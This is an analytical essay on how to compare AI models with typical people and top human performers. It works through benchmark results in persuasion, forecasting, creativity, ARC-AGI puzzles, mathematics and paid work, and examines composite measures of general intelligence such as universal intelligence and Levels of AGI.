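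METR assumes that multiplying the time a task takes people by a given factor always adds the same amount of difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian tested this on the results of 26 models by replacing the straight line in METR's formula with a flexible curve, shared by all the models, that can rise at different rates for short and long tasks. The flexible curve predicted held-out results better than the straight line did. It was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so a 30-minute task is not much harder for AI than a 2-minute one. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Measured by difficulty for AI, R in the example would be well below 0.5.

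Overall, the time a task takes people is still a good guide to its difficulty, and hours are easier to understand than the units of most tests. But even within METR's set, the link between time and difficulty is loose for individual tasks. METR estimated GPT-5's horizon at 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

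### METR's cautions and its newest tests

METR warns against reading an 8-hour horizon as the ability to do a day's work. Its professionals were new to each project, so they are more like a new employee or a freelance contractor than somebody who has worked on the code for years. The tasks also have clear instructions and results that a computer can mark, whereas most jobs involve other people and less definite standards of success. In METR's follow-up work, models performed substantially worse when the marking considered the quality of the whole result.

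The horizon also depends on the choice of tasks. METR (2026) reported that changing its task set and testing software raised its estimate for GPT-5 by 55% and lowered its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57%. Horizons differ more between fields. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to other work, including self-driving and the use of ordinary computer programs. METR expects horizons to range over several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks, so a single model could have a horizon of minutes in one job and days in another.

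Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that METR's chart greatly overstates what AI can do in practice. He points to data from inside OpenAI and Google, where the tasks that models complete on real projects are much shorter. He writes that OpenAI's internal horizon at an 80% success rate grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart had predicted. This is a good objection to using the horizon to forecast performance on ordinary work, but a weaker one to the measurement itself, since METR had already said that its tasks are cleaner than real ones.

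METR's newest tests include some of this messier work. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents results from November 2026 for public models on work relevant to AI research. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article, the update adds much longer tasks and some that require judgement. METR asked models to design new tests for AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. They did better at coding, where a computer can check the answer and developers can use that check in training.

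### A scale fitted only to models

The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research organisation Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks into one number. Like METR's horizon, it relies on item response theory, but as Nguyen and Fithian explain, it doesn't tie the result to any outside measure such as human time. This lets Epoch include benchmarks on which nobody has timed people, but it also makes the units harder to interpret.

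Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on the index, Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 162. These scores are unrelated to IQ, though they look similar, and a score of 100 doesn't represent an average person. The index puts Astra 2 points ahead of Fable, but we can't calculate R without scores for T and G.

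To place people on the index, a researcher would need their results on several of its benchmarks, and the gaps in difficulty between benchmarks would have to be the same for people as for models. A single total could also hide differences that matter for the comparison. Lee gives separate scores for mathematics, where Astra set a record of 170, and for software engineering, where it scored 164, below Fable's 167.

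The top of the index may also not be above the level of a human professional. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch's work. The six included the two models with the highest scores on the index, but none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

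## Tasks on which models, typical people and top performers have all been measured

The most direct way to find R is to give the same task to a model, ordinary people and the best available performers. Few studies include all three. Many leave out ordinary people, perhaps because experts make more interesting opponents.

We can answer part of the question with an incomplete set of scores. If a model scores above the typical person, we only need to know whether it also scores above the top human to tell whether R is above or below 1.

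### Persuasion

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) measured how well AI models, typical people and top performers persuade others. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI model or a human persuader, and then rated their agreement again. They were not told whether their partner was an AI or a human. The researchers measured persuasion as the change in rating beyond that of a control group, which chatted with an AI about a neutral subject.

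The ordinary persuaders were 132 online workers, chosen to be representative of the UK. The top performers were 56 debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four of them were world champions. The debaters chose the policies, spent about eight paid hours researching them and could win up to £1,000. On average, the online workers shifted opinions by 4.7 points, the debaters by 8.3 and the AI models by 12.9. The models are above G, and

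R = (12.9 − 4.7) / (8.3 − 4.7) = 8.2 / 3.6 ≈ 2.3

R depends on which group is chosen as G. Before the main experiment, 1,154 online workers competed in a persuasion tournament, and 87 of the best went on to shift opinions by an average of 7.2 points. Using them as G gives an R of 3.3. Most of the debaters later returned for eight hours of coaching, in which they could practise against the AI and see what it would have said in their place. They then shifted opinions by 9.7 points, which gives an R of 1.6. These values of R are rough, because the human averages are uncertain by 1.5 to 2 points either way. The ranking is much more certain, because the models beat every group by a clear margin. The best individual persuader, at an estimated 9.9 points, was 4 points behind the models.

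The distance from T to G also reflects differences in preparation and pay. The online workers had no time to prepare and earned £12 an hour. With the debaters' preparation time and pay, they would probably have done better, which would shorten both distances but raise R.

Much of the models' lead came from speed. They replied almost instantly with 294 words on average, while a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers held the models to roughly the debaters' pace and length, the models tied with the coached debaters, so R was about 1. Under these limits, they made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, compared with 37 at full speed. Across the groups, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did.

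A political campaign would use the fast models, so the higher R is the relevant one. The slow models are a better guide to how persuasive an AI is per word. Even that comparison may be unfair to the people, because they couldn't paste in prepared text or type while they waited for a reply.

The researchers also tested fundraising. People could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to Claude Opus 4.6 or to a professional canvasser from a firm that used to raise money for the charity. Compared with the control group, the model raised 21.3 pence more per person and the canvassers 6.6 pence more. No ordinary people acted as fundraisers, so T was not measured. If they would have raised between 0 and 6.6 pence, R is at least 3.2. But the canvassers may not be a good G, because in a separate test on policy proposals they shifted opinions by 6.9 points, slightly less than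 the best online workers.

These effects had mostly faded when Hackenburg and colleagues asked people about the same policies five to ten months later. The models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4. The human figures combine ordinary people with experts, so they can't be used to calculate R for lasting persuasion.

### Forecasting

ForecastBench is a benchmark on which people and AI systems estimate the probability of future events, so no model can have memorized the answers. It uses the Brier score, the average of (p − o)², where p is the forecast and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

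T is the median forecast of a group from the general public, and G is that of a group of superforecasters, people with an exceptional record in forecasting tournaments. In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported scores of 0.101 for GPT-4.5, the best model at the time, and 0.081 for the superforecasters, where lower is better. The public's forecast had fallen from second to 22nd on the leaderboard in a year, so GPT-4.5 was between T and G, and R was below 1. R was above one half only if the public's score was higher than 0.121.

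Since then the best systems have roughly caught up. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, from July 2026, found several systems statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. For the leading system, made by Cassi AI, the test of equal accuracy had a p-value of 0.41, so the data are consistent with a tie but don't prove one. An R of about 1 is a reasonable estimate. However, the superforecasters last made predictions for the benchmark in 2024, so comparing them with newer systems depends on a statistical extrapolation. The Forecasting Research Institute planned to survey them again in autumn 2026.

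Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, takes a less favorable view of AI in its article *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* (2026). On questions taken from prediction markets, where people bet on events, the superforecasters' Brier score in spring 2026 was about 0.039 and the best AI's was 0.059. If the typical person did no worse than someone who always predicts 50%, R was at most (0.25 − 0.059) / (0.25 − 0.039), or 0.91. By July, Cassi's system ranked above the superforecasters on these questions too.

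One problem with using these scores for R is that both human points are medians of crowds, and a crowd's median forecast can score better than its members do on average. Suppose three people give chances of 50%, 70% and 90% to an event that then happens. Their Brier scores are 0.25, 0.09 and 0.01, which average 0.117, but their median forecast of 70% scores 0.09. A reader raised this with the Forecasting Research Institute and suggested comparing a single model with a single superforecaster. That would be fairer to GPT-4.5, but Cassi's system combines forecasts from several models, so it is already a kind of crowd.

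The other problem is that on market questions, forecasters can see the market's current price. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) examined the 527 human and AI forecasters that ForecastBench had tested by August. None reliably beat the price, and 442 did worse. Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came closest. An ordinary person who copied the price would therefore have done about as well as the superforecasters, which would leave almost no distance between T and G and make R one tiny number divided by another.

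Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that AI systems also finished first, second and fifth among hundreds of entrants in the Metaculus Cup, an open tournament that ended in September 2026. People finished third and fourth. A typical adult would almost certainly have scored worse than the person in third place, though we don't know by how much. If that person is G, the winning system is above G and R is above 1.

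A single tournament is weak evidence, though, because luck affects who wins, and the best of many AI entrants is more likely to have been lucky than an entrant picked in advance. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with one of the AI companies, describes such results as closer to exhibition matches than to strict head-to-head contests.

These systems get much of their accuracy from the amount of work they can do. The same forecaster says that in half an hour a language model can do research that would take him a week. One company's system read election results in Amharic for a question about Ethiopia. Developers can also give a system old news, ask it to predict what happened next, and repeat the test with different instructions. People can't practise this way because they remember what happened.

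The description of A should therefore include the whole system. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* estimates that general models such as ChatGPT and Claude are about six months behind specialised forecasting systems. It also says that good results may not carry over to conditional questions, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a stock market crash. AI did much worse on these about a year earlier, and the experts Scott Alexander spoke to thought it was still behind the top superforecasters.

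### Creativity

On one test of creativity, the models score between the typical person and the top humans. The University of Toronto's *AI more creative than most* describes a study in *Scientific Reports* by Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues, who compared language models such as GPT-4 with 100,000 people. In the test, the Divergent Association Task, each person or model lists ten words that are as different from each other as possible. A computer then calculates the average distance in meaning between the words. For example, "cat" is farther from "thimble" than from "dog".

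The models scored higher than the average person but far below the most creative quarter of participants, and even further below the most creative tenth. If T is the average participant and G is the average of the top tenth, R is below 1.

If human scores follow a bell curve, the average member of the top quarter is 1.27 standard deviations above the overall average, and the average member of the top tenth is 1.75 above it. A model that scores below the top quarter's average then has an R below 0.72 if G is the top tenth's average, or below 0.41 if G is a 1-in-1,000 performer.

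These results are for older models, since GPT-4 came out in 2023. Jay Olson, who developed the test and co-wrote the study, noted that newer models had outperformed earlier versions but thought progress might level off.

The researchers gave people and models the same instructions and asked each model many times. Using only a model's best attempt would have raised A without making the model more creative. Tools could matter even more. A model that could run a program with the same table of word distances could search for ten words that are almost as far apart as possible, and would probably beat everyone. People's scores on this task correlate with their scores on other creative tasks such as writing, but a score a model got by searching a table would not be evidence of how well it writes.

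### Unfamiliar puzzles

ARC-AGI-3 consists of small video games that come without instructions. The player sees a grid of coloured cells, has a few controls, and must work out the rules and how to win. The games avoid words, numbers and cultural symbols, so ordinary people can attempt them without special knowledge. François Chollet, who designed the benchmark, thinks of intelligence as how efficiently someone acquires new skills, so the score depends on how many actions the player needs.

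For *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation tested 486 members of the public at a centre in San Francisco, paying each $115 to $140 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for every game solved. About ten people tried each game. Each had one attempt of up to 30 minutes, and the foundation kept the game only if at least two people completed it.

The claim that humans can solve 100% of the games means only that somebody solved each one. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports that all ten people who tried one public game solved it, but only six of the twelve who tried another did. A typical person would therefore fail some games and score below 100%.

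A model's score on each level is

S = (h / a)²

where a is the number of actions the model takes and h is the human baseline. Thinking doesn't count as an action. A model that needs twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25%, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1%. Later levels have more weight, and testers stop a model that takes five times the human number of actions.

The baseline for each level is roughly the median number of actions among the people who completed it. If only two of ten people complete a game, the baseline for its last level comes from the best fifth of the panel. On an easy game, the baseline is close to the typical person's result. The foundation has also changed how it sets the baseline. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reports that at the launch in March 2026, the baseline was the result of the second-best of ten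 players. If the second-best player takes 10 actions and the median player 14, a model that takes 14 scores 51% under the old rule and 100% under the new one.

momom2, in *momom2's shortform*, complains that the scoring sets people at 100% by definition, punishes anything worse and hardly measures anything better. For our purposes this is a fair criticism. A level score can exceed the baseline's by only a small amount and no total can exceed 100%, so the benchmark can't show how far the best players are ahead of everyone else.

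When ARC-AGI-3 launched, every leading model scored 0.5% or less. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% in July. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that Astra scored 62.7% in the Standard setup and 99.9% in the Provider Adapter setup on the 55 semi-private games, which the public can't see.

In the Standard setup, the model keeps only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between actions and condenses long histories to fit in its memory. The setup affected Astra's score more than its reasoning effort did. Astra scored 96.7% with the Adapter and reasoning effort set to "none", compared with 62.7% in the Standard setup at maximum effort.

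ARC Prize prefers the Standard setup for comparing models, since it gives them all the same interface. The Adapter seems fairer for comparing a model with people, because the human players could remember their earlier moves. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet accepts general settings that any customer can use but rejects software made for the benchmark. GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 7.8% officially and 38.3% with similar memory settings. That is about a fivefold rise, but OpenAI's post, *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), claims a threefold one, so the two figures may not come from the same games.

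It is also easy to mix up setups when comparing models. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including its own, compared Astra's score with the Adapter (99.9%) to Sol's score without it (7.8%).

Models that fall short of people in different ways can get the same score. A model that needed 26% more actions than the baseline on every level would score about 63%, and so would one that matched the baseline on most levels and failed the rest. The second pattern is probably more accurate, since ARC Prize found that leading models usually play about as efficiently as a person once they understand a game.

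With the Adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the baseline on 96% of the levels, and 51.7% fewer on average, which puts it above T on this measure. To calculate R, we would also need to know how many actions the best players used. R would be about 1 if they used half as many as the baseline, and about 2 if they used a quarter fewer. The foundation has published 342 step-by-step records of people playing the public games, so somebody could calculate G for those games, although they are easier than the ones in Astra's test.

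Astra's 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of the 55 games, while the human players earned about $13 per game before bonuses. In another test, Astra could write and run its own programs, and it built maze solvers and other tools for particular games. The human players had no tools, not even a scratch pad, so ARC Prize attributes that result to the model and its tools together.

Models may also have had more practice than the human players, who had only just encountered this kind of game. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* notes that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public and could have trained it on similar puzzles. Opus 5 improved on its predecessor much less on a private set of puzzle games than on ARC-AGI-3, and it did worse than the older model when a game combined rules in an unfamiliar way. This doesn't prove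 that Anthropic trained for the benchmark.

The previous benchmark, ARC-AGI-2, has a score for ordinary people but none for the best. According to *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark*, an average person solves 60% of its puzzles. Opus 5 solved 90.4%. Since nobody can score more than 100%, the top human is at most 40 percentage points above the typical person, and R is at least 30.4/40, or 0.76. The technical paper gives another average, 75%, which *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed* discusses. Using 75% as T, R is at least 0.62. If the best people scored below 90.4%, R is above 1 with either average.

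### Mathematics

The International Mathematical Olympiad is a contest for the best school pupils from each country. Contestants have two sessions of four and a half hours to solve six problems, worth 7 points each. In 2026, 7 of the 666 contestants had a perfect score of 42. AI companies claim that their models have also achieved perfect scores.

A typical adult would probably score zero or close to it. If the model and the top human both score 42, the test's ceiling, R is 1. The contest also has a floor, since an adult who nearly solved a problem and one who can't add fractions would both score zero.

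Scores near zero distort R even when nobody reaches the top. Suppose a model scores 28 and the best contestant 42. With T at 0, R is 28/42, or 0.67. If an extended test with easier problems showed that the typical person was really the equivalent of 42 points below zero, R would be (28 + 42) / (42 + 42), or 0.83. Adding the same amount to both distances always moves R closer to 1. A test that is too hard for the typical person therefore makes R too low when the model is below G, and too high when it is above G. It doesn't change which of them is ahead. (Logits don't solve the problem. The logit of a score of 0% is minus infinity, so R has no value at all.)

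A typical person would also score zero on FrontierMath, because its problems are at or near the level of mathematical research and hardly any adults could solve one. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 98% on Tier 4, the hardest set. With T at zero and G no higher than 100%, R is at least 0.98. It is probably far above 1, because the problems come from many specialised fields and few mathematicians could solve most of them. If the best person could solve 20%, R would be 4.9.

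Nobody knows the figure for G. Epoch AI, which runs FrontierMath, has held a competition on its problems for teams of mathematicians, but a team can pool its members' knowledge, so its score may be much higher than any one person's. Anyone designing a fair test would also have to decide how much time to allow, because a mathematician who can't solve a research problem in an afternoon may be able to solve it in a month after reading the right papers.

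Repeated attempts can greatly improve a model's results in mathematics. If a model solves a problem on 30% of its attempts, it has an 83% chance of solving it at least once in five independent attempts. This helps only if someone can pick out the correct solution, but a computer can often check a numerical answer, and some systems generate many solutions and choose among them. An Olympiad contestant hands in only one solution per problem, so a developer who reports a model's score should say how many attempts it made, who chose the final answer and how much the process cost.

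### Paid work

Tests based on paid work measure something closer to what employers want to know, but they usually compare models only with professionals. In GDPval, OpenAI's test of tasks from a range of occupations, expert graders compare a model's work with a professional's without knowing which is which. The main result is how often the graders prefer the model's work or rate the two as equal.

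This compares a model with a professional but doesn't show how far either is from a typical person. Most adults can't draft a legal brief or design a machine part, so T would again be close to zero on many of the tasks. The professionals also aren't necessarily the best in their fields, so they are a doubtful choice for G.

Suppose the graders prefer the language model's work 70% of the time, with no ties. In the Rasch model, this puts the language model ln(0.7/0.3), or 0.85 logits, above the professional. R is then 1.85 if the professional is 1 logit above the typical person, but 1.17 if the professional is 5 logits above. A researcher could measure the distance between the professional and the typical person by asking graders to compare professionals' work with that of ordinary adults, though the adults would need enough time and the same reference materials.

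OpenAI had also reported no GDPval score for its newest flagship, GPT-6 Astra, as of late October, according to EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026). This leaves open whether Astra meets the standard of economically valuable work in OpenAI's definition of artificial general intelligence.

### R by task

The table uses the newest result for each task. It also includes GPT-4.5's forecasts as a historical record. "Missing" means the group has no suitable score.

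| Task and model | Typical person (T) | Top human (G) | Model (A) | Position of A | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changing opinions, AI at full speed | 4.7 points (online workers) | 8.3 points (elite debaters) | 12.9 points | Above G | 2.3 |
| Changing opinions, AI at human speed | 4.7 points (online workers) | 9.7 points (coached debaters) | About 9.7 points | Level with G | About 1 |
| Raising donations, Claude Opus 4.6 | Missing | 6.6 pence (canvassers) | 21.3 pence | Above G | At least 3.2, if T is between 0 and G |
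| ForecastBench, GPT-4.5 (2025) | Worse than the model (public median) | Brier score 0.081 (superforecaster median) | 0.101 | Between T and G | Below 1 |
| ForecastBench, Cassi AI (July 2026) | Worse than the model (public median) | Superforecaster median | Statistically tied with G | Level with G | About 1 |
| Metaculus Cup (September 2026) | Missing | Third place | First place | Above G | Above 1 |
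| Naming unrelated words, GPT-4 and others | Average of 100,000 people | Top tenth | Above average, below the top quarter | Between T and G | Below 0.72, if scores follow a bell curve |
| ARC-AGI-2, Claude Opus 5 | 60% | Missing | 90.4% | Above T | At least 0.76 |
| ARC-AGI-3, GPT-6 Astra with Provider Adapter | Median of those who completed each level | Missing | Fewer actions on 96% of levels | Above T | Unknown |
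| Mathematical Olympiad (2026) | Near 0 | 42 of 42 | 42 of 42, by companies' own claims | Level with G | 1, but set by the limits of the test |
| FrontierMath Tier 4, GPT-6 Astra | Near 0 | Missing | 98%, by OpenAI's own claim | Above T | At least 0.98 |
| GDPval, GPT-6 Astra | Missing | Professionals, not necessarily the best | Missing | Unknown | Unknown |

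## Combining uneven abilities into one measure of general intelligence

The best AI models are better than elite debaters at changing people's opinions, but GPT-4 was only somewhat above average at naming unrelated words. The gaps can be even wider within one test. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, scored 145 on verbal ability and 81 on perceptual ability. An ability profile is jagged if it is far above people on some abilities and below them on others. Anyone who wants one R for general intelligence has to weight the separate scores in such a profile and combine them into a composite score.

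### Two meanings of "closer"

Suppose four abilities are each measured in human standard deviations from the median. The typical person scores 0 on all four, a top human scores 3 on all four, and a model scores 5, 4, −3 and −2. The model's average is 1 and the top human's is 3, so R is 0.33 and the model is much closer to the typical person than the top human is.

We can also treat each profile as a point in space and measure the straight line between two points:

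model to typical person = √(5² + 4² + 3² + 2²) = √54 ≈ 7.3

top human to typical person = √(3² + 3² + 3² + 3²) = √36 = 6

R is now 1.22, and the model is farther from the typical person than the top human is.

The average measures the model's overall capability, so its weaknesses cancel most of its strengths. Departures from T in either direction increase the profile distance, which measures how unlike a typical person the model is. Somebody at (−5, −4, −3, −2) would also be 7.3 from T, so a large profile distance isn't evidence of greater ability. Ordinary people are typically about 2 from T in this example, because hardly anyone is at the median on all four abilities.

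There are other reasonable ways to compare the same three profiles.

| Method | Typical person | Top human | Model | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0 | 3 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Average of percentiles | 50 | 99.9 | 50.6 | 0.01 |
| Best ability only | 0 | 3 | 5 | 1.67 |
| Worst ability only | 0 | 3 | −3 | 1 (model below T) |
| Distance from T | 0 | 6 | 7.3 | 1.22 |
| Distance from T, adjusted for correlations | 0 | 3.8 | 10.1 | 2.7 |

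Averaging percentiles puts the model almost level with T, because no strength, however large, can add more than 50 points. The last row accounts for the correlations between people's abilities, assuming a correlation of 0.5 between each pair. With these correlations, somebody who is excellent at all four abilities is less unusual than somebody who is brilliant at two and very poor at the other two.

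People who agree to use the average still have to choose weights. If the model's two strong abilities count for 40% each and the weak ones for 10% each, its score is 3.1, just above the top human's. If the weak abilities count for 40% each and the strong ones for 10% each, its score is −1.1, below the typical person's.

The choice of weights doesn't always affect whether R is below 1. If a model is between T and G on every ability, it is also between them on every weighted average, so R is below 1. If it is at least as good as G on every ability, R is at least 1. These rules extend the ones for a single ordinal scale to several abilities, and a profile is jagged if neither applies.

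### A score over every possible environment

In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed a mathematical rule for the weights. They surveyed about 70 definitions of intelligence and summed them up as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", according to *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011).

In their framework, an agent and an environment take turns. The environment sends an observation and a reward, and the agent replies with an action. Almost any game, exam or job can take this form. In one of their examples, the agent guesses whether two tossed coins will show 0, 1 or 2 heads, and gets a reward of 1 if right. With fair coins, always guessing one head earns the reward half the time, and always guessing two earns it a quarter of the time.

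The agent's universal intelligence is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), added up over every environment μ in E

Here π is the agent, or more exactly the rule it uses to choose each action based on everything that has happened so far. E is the set of all environments that follow computable rules and whose rewards never add up to more than 1. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in environment μ. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on a chosen computer, called the reference machine.

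The term 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight, which is about one in a thousand for an environment with a 10-bit program and about one in a million for one with a 20-bit program. Legg and Hutter give simple environments more weight because they want to reward agents for using Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits. Someone who sees the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 should expect 10 next, although the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces those four numbers for k = 1 to 4 and gives 58 for k = 5.

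Unlike IQ points, the units of Υ have a clear meaning. A difference in Υ is a difference in expected reward, weighted over all environments. But nobody can calculate Υ, because it depends on K, which is incomputable. As *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011) explains, proving that a program is the shortest requires ruling out every shorter one, but some of those never finish running, and no general method can tell which ones (the halting problem). Legg and Hutter acknowledge in *Tests of Machine Intelligence* (2007) that a practical test needs a replacement for K, possibly one that also takes a program's running time into account.

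The weights also favour simple environments very strongly. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that an agent's score depends almost entirely on environments with a complexity of 100 bits or less, although almost all environments are more complex than that. A computer needs about 100 bits to store a dozen letters of text. The ability to run a hospital would therefore hardly affect an agent's score, unless the reference machine happened to have a very short description of hospitals.

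A different reference machine changes K by no more than a fixed number of bits, but 20 extra bits make a weight about a million times smaller. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), Jan Leike and Hutter himself conclude that the measure is "entirely subjective". They take any computable way of behaving, even one as foolish as always repeating the same action, and construct an environment that acts normally while the agent behaves this way but gives no more reward once it does anything else. A reference machine on which this environment has a very short description gives it most of the weight, so the foolish agent scores close to the maximum. AIXI, the idealised agent with the highest possible score on the original measure, scores close to the minimum under another reference machine.

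Changing the reference machine can therefore put T, G and A in a different order, unlike changing from Celsius to Fahrenheit. According to *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), Legg and Hutter suggested restricting the choice, for instance to the machine with the fewest internal states. That would stop people from picking a machine to favour a particular agent, but it wouldn't show that the resulting weights are right for comparing people with language models.

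### How quickly a system learns

François Chollet, who designed the ARC-AGI puzzles, argued in 2019 that AI researchers switch between two ideas of intelligence. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* describes these as success at particular tasks and the flexibility to deal with new ones. Psychologists similarly distinguish crystallized intelligence, the knowledge and skill a person has accumulated, from fluid intelligence, the capacity to reason about unfamiliar problems.

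Chollet himself defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, taking into account the knowledge and experience it starts with. On this definition, a model that knows far more than any person could still rank below a typical person. If a top human needs 3 games to reach a certain standard at a new card game, a typical person needs 10 and the model needs 100, the model is the slowest learner of the three, even if it can recite the rules of every published card game.

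R again depends on the units. If we count games, the model is 90 games from the typical person and the top human is 7 games away, so R is about 13. If we count progress per game, the speeds are 0.01 for the model, 0.1 for the typical person and 0.33 for the top human, so R is 0.39. Both units are legitimate because the model is below T, and in that case the order alone can't determine whether R is above 1.

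It is also unclear when to start counting experience. If training counts, the model has had far more practice than any person and is a very inefficient learner. If we count only from the start of the game, newer models look much better. GPT-6 Astra, in its more favourable setup, needed fewer actions than the human baseline on most levels of ARC-AGI-3. People also bring a childhood of experience and whatever evolution has built into their brains. An employer who wants to know how soon a system will be useful in a new job should count from the first day, while someone judging the learning process itself should include the training.

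### Levels based on percentiles

Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a simpler scheme in 2023, called Levels of AGI (artificial general intelligence). *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) lists its levels. A "Competent" system performs at least as well as the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an "Expert" system reaches at least the 90th, and a "Virtuoso" system at least the 99th. A system at the highest level, "Superhuman", outperforms all humans.

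The scheme treats breadth separately, as either narrow or general. The Go program AlphaGo and the chess computer Deep Blue are "Virtuoso Narrow AI". A general system has to reach the required percentile on most tasks. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) rates the systems of about 2024 by this standard as only "Emerging AGI", the level below Competent. Our model at (5, 4, −3, −2) would not be a Competent AGI either, because it is above the median on only two of its four abilities.

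These levels are ordinal, so subtracting their numbers wouldn't give a meaningful R. If skill follows a bell curve, the step from the 50th to the 90th percentile is 1.28 standard deviations and the step from the 90th to the 99th is 1.04, while the step to Superhuman depends on how skilled the best person is. The levels also compare systems with skilled adults, but we need a comparison with all adults. The median adult skilled at drafting contracts is presumably a lawyer, while the median adult has never drafted one, so a Competent system may be far above T.

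Later writers sometimes drop the word "skilled". *From AGI to ASI* (2026) uses "AGI" for a system at the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks, and equates this with Competent AGI. It adds that the first such system will be superhuman on many tasks, because current models already are. In our example, raising the model's two weak abilities to the human median gives it a profile of (5, 4, 0, 0). The model then only matches the typical person on half of its abilities, but its average is 2.25, three quarters of the way to G.

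Treating breadth as a yes-or-no matter also loses much information. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes a critique by Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, who instead propose five levels of generality, the highest being for a system that can do the entire range of human cognitive tasks. But counting tasks can mislead too. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) observes that a system ahead of people in 80% of domains may be very close to AGI or very far from it, depending on what is in the other 20%. A definition that requires expert performance on *all* tasks avoids this problem because it doesn't need to weight tasks by importance, but it can't measure an uneven system's progress.

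### Ten abilities, ten points each

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) goes further and produces a single percentage. It defines AGI as a system whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of a well-educated adult. Its list of ten abilities comes from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed by factor analysis of many human tests and which underlies most modern IQ tests. Each ability contributes up to 10 percentage points.

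| Ability | An example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Decide whether a sandwich takes longer to make than bread | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typing errors in a passage | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Work out a probability for several dice | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Discover a hidden rule for sorting cards | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Put a few nonsense words in alphabetical order | 2 | 4 |
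| Long-term memory storage | Recall a shopping list from an earlier conversation | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List many uses for a pencil | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Find the flat shape that folds into a cube | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Decide which of two notes is higher | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Draw circles quickly with a computer mouse | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27 | 57 |

These results are historical, but in August 2026 the project's website still gave the same two totals and listed no later model. Hendrycks and colleagues don't rely on one fixed set of questions. Anyone can test a system on the kinds of task they specify, using the best tests available, and calculate a total. This makes it harder for developers to train for the test, but two graders may give the same system different totals.

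We can't calculate R from the percentage, because the top of the scale is a well-educated adult who has mastered everything on the list, and anyone more capable also gets 100%. In mathematics, GPT-5 already has all 10 points, as would both a good student who has learned calculus and the winner of a mathematical Olympiad. The typical person scores below 100%, because most adults can't do calculus. If T were at 80%, GPT-5 would be 23 points below T, but G could be no more than 20 points above it, so the scale's upper limit alone would make R at least 1.15.

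Because the scale caps each ability at 10 points, it also doesn't show how far a model exceeds that level in its strongest abilities. A model could solve research problems in mathematics and speak a hundred languages without scoring any higher, yet still lose up to 10 points for each weakness. The cap is reasonable for Hendrycks and colleagues, who want to know whether a system has all the basic abilities of an educated adult, but it leaves out most of the evidence relevant to comparing a model with someone like Einstein.

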